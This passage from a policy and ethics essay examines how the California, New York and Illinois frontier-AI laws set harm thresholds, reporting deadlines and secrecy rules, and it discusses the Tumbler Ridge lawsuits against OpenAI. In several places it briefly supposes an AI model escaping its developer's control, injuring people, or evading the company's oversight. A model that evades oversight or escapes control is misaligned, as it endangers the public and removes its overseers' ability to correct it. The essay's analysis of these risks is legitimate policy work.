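| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
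| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |

The figure of 50 is recent. New York's first version put it at 100, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and legislators lowered it when they amended the law in 2026. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that an earlier draft of California's bill also used 100. Philosophers who believe in moral thresholds struggle to explain why the line should fall at one number rather than another.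 Legislators can justify an exact number more easily because developers need a definite rule, just as drivers need a definite speed limit. A state agency also resembles Taurek's Coast Guard captain, who uses resources that belong to everyone, so even a follower of Taurek might let it consider how many people are in danger.

The alternative test, $1 billion in property damage, is a bolder way of adding up harms. Under the law, an AI system that stole $2 from each of a billion people in one attack would cause a catastrophe, but one that killed 50 people and damaged little property would not. A believer in limited aggregation would say that no number of $2 thefts can outweigh even one death, because nobody may let a stranger die to save $2. The legislators were only deciding which risks developers must plan for, not ranking the two disasters, but it is still odd to leave out the 50 deaths.

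Once more than 50 people are in danger, the number makes almost no legal difference. A developer has the same deadline and reports to the same officials whether 51 people are in danger or 8 billion. In Illinois the fine depends on how severe the violation is, but it can't exceed $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for a later one. A developer that expected to lose $10 billion by reporting a danger would have little financial reason to fear the fine. New York's legislators wrote in their preamble that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", as an additive view recommends, but their reporting rules don't become stricter as the number of people in danger rises above 50.

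### When one injury is enough

Harm to one person can also trigger a report. In New York and Illinois, a critical safety incident includes any death or bodily injury that results from a developer losing control of a frontier model, or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The 24-hour deadline doesn't depend on how many people are in danger. If an escaped model has injured one person and is about to kill another, the developer must tell a suitable authority within a day.

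But the developer in the one-person case would have nothing to report. Nobody has stolen its model or lost control of it, and the fault has not hurt anyone yet. The billions case may fall outside these rules too, although the expected number of deaths is 8 million. If the fault made a medical assistant recommend a fatal dose to one user in a thousand, at random, the deaths would be millions of separate accidents rather than a single incident, and an honest mistake about a dose isn't murder. Under these laws, the source of the danger matters more than the number of people it threatens.

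The single-incident rule also runs contrary to the ex post view in the ethics of risk, which gives people stronger claims if their risks are independent than if they will all be harmed or spared together. The legislators gave special attention to shared disasters, perhaps because ordinary lawsuits handle them badly. A company that has killed thousands of people at once may not have enough money to compensate their families.

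None of these reports goes directly to the people in danger. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. Officials may pass a report to other parts of government, and each state will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Before a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, though it may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. For models that only its own staff use, the developer sends the summaries to officials in confidence, normally every three months.

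These duties mostly require informing the government rather than warning the people in danger. Secrecy can be reasonable when publicity would help attackers. But if officials do nothing, the people at risk may never learn that there was anything to object to.

Those people also cannot enforce the Illinois law, because only the Attorney General may sue under it. Tarasoff's parents, by contrast, could sue the people who had failed to warn her. In the philosophers' terms, the duty is directed at the victim under tort law, but the developer owes it to the state under the Illinois law. The Illinois law leaves other legal duties in place, so a victim could still bring an ordinary lawsuit.

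The number 50 also matters for employees. Illinois protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that their company poses a "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. They may report this to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company. An engineer who knew of a fault that would kill one user might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead. The employer's claim to secrecy is therefore weaker when more than 50 people are in danger, which is the third of the five places where numbers might matter.

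### The Tumbler Ridge account

When a user seems dangerous, a developer is in something like the psychologist's position. In June 2025 OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar because of her conversations about gun violence, but didn't alert the police. On 10 February 2026 she shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at her former school, and then killed herself.

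British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the police and that leaders including chief executive Sam Altman overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). Survivors accuse the company of a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). OpenAI responds that its reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for telling the police (EconoTimes, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*).

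On 7 December OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), it argued that it doesn't have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a "readily identifiable person". It also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

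The courts may well decide that a chatbot company isn't enough like a therapist. The other half of the argument is harder to defend morally, because it suggests that a threat to a whole school could create a weaker duty than a threat to one named pupil. The pupils of one school are also the kind of identifiable group that Richardson allowed for, if the company knows which school the user means.

OpenAI could make a better argument from the number of reports it might have to send. Richardson quoted a calculation in which one person in 1,000 will kill and a test is right 95 per cent of the time. If officials tested 100,000 people, they would pick out 95 killers and 4,995 harmless people. Tobriner objected that this example concerned locking people up, not warning anyone, but the problem of false alarms is much worse for a chatbot.

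Suppose one in a million of a chatbot's billion users is planning a murder, and an automatic filter is right 99 per cent of the time. It would flag 990 people who were planning murders and about 10 million who weren't. The police couldn't investigate them all, and many innocent people would have to explain a short story or an angry joke to the police.

A company needs some threshold before it sends automatic alerts to the police. The need for a threshold is a weaker defence if, as the plaintiffs allege, trained staff had already read the conversations and recommended calling the police.

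OpenAI's threshold reportedly depends on how credible and imminent a plan is, not on how many people it would kill. Someone who adds up claims would also take the number of people into account. If there is a 10 per cent chance that one user will kill eight people and a 50 per cent chance that another will kill one, the expected deaths are 0.8 and 0.5, so on this view the company should be quicker to report the first user. Someone who compares people one at a time, by the risk each faces ex ante, would give priority to reporting the second user, whose intended victim faces five times the risk of anyone in the first case.

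Justice Tobriner seems to have thought that higher stakes can justify acting on weaker evidence. In *Tarasoff*, he doubted that a therapist would be free to keep quiet about a patient's plan to assassinate the President just because the prediction might be wrong. Such an assassination would kill one person, as an ordinary murder does, but it would affect many more people.

### What the public hears about dangers to everyone

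When a developer's own models might endanger everybody, people outside the company depend largely on what it publishes about itself. New York and Illinois forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though they excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that removes something from a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as security and trade secrets allow. A summary of a risk assessment does little to help readers protect themselves, but they can use it to object or to ask for stricter rules.

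A published summary may still leave out something important. From 2028, the Illinois law will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year. These auditors may see the unredacted documents. The developer must publish their report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact that too. The auditors check whether the developer has followed the law's rules on managing and disclosing risk, not whether its models are safe.

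The public could therefore get a more reassuring account of the risks than the auditors do. A company may have good reasons to withhold details, such as security. Without such a reason, a company that has already accepted the embarrassment of publishing a risk assessment can't easily justify leaving out the parts that would worry people most.

How reassuring a published assessment should be also depends on whether people's claims to a warning can be added together. Suppose the assessment put the chance that everyone dies at one in 10,000. Each person would have a fairly weak claim if we compared people one at a time, based on the risk each faced beforehand (ex ante). But if we added up their claims, the duty to warn would be very strong, because the same risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

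News of a danger can also come from a company's staff. Mills, for example, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their strongest internal models can be safely released. Such a report gives people a reason to ask questions, but a proper warning would have to explain what could go wrong and how likely it is. If a company holds back a model, it may reduce the danger, but people still won't know what the danger was.

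If developers acted as though people's claims added up, they would give their fullest and quickest warnings about threats to everyone. In practice, a police report about one user can be far more specific than a public warning, partly because a name and threatening messages are firmer evidence than a worry about what a future model might do. But a company also has much more to lose by announcing that its main product endangers the world than by reporting one customer. Reluctance to make that announcement fits the view that the required sacrifice doesn't rise with the number of people at risk, but it fits self-interest equally well.

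A model that only its developer's staff use can be dangerous too, for example if it evades the company's oversight. It could then endanger people who had never used or heard of it. Under the New York and Illinois laws, the developer would send officials a confidential summary of any assessment of that danger, and the public would have no right to see it.
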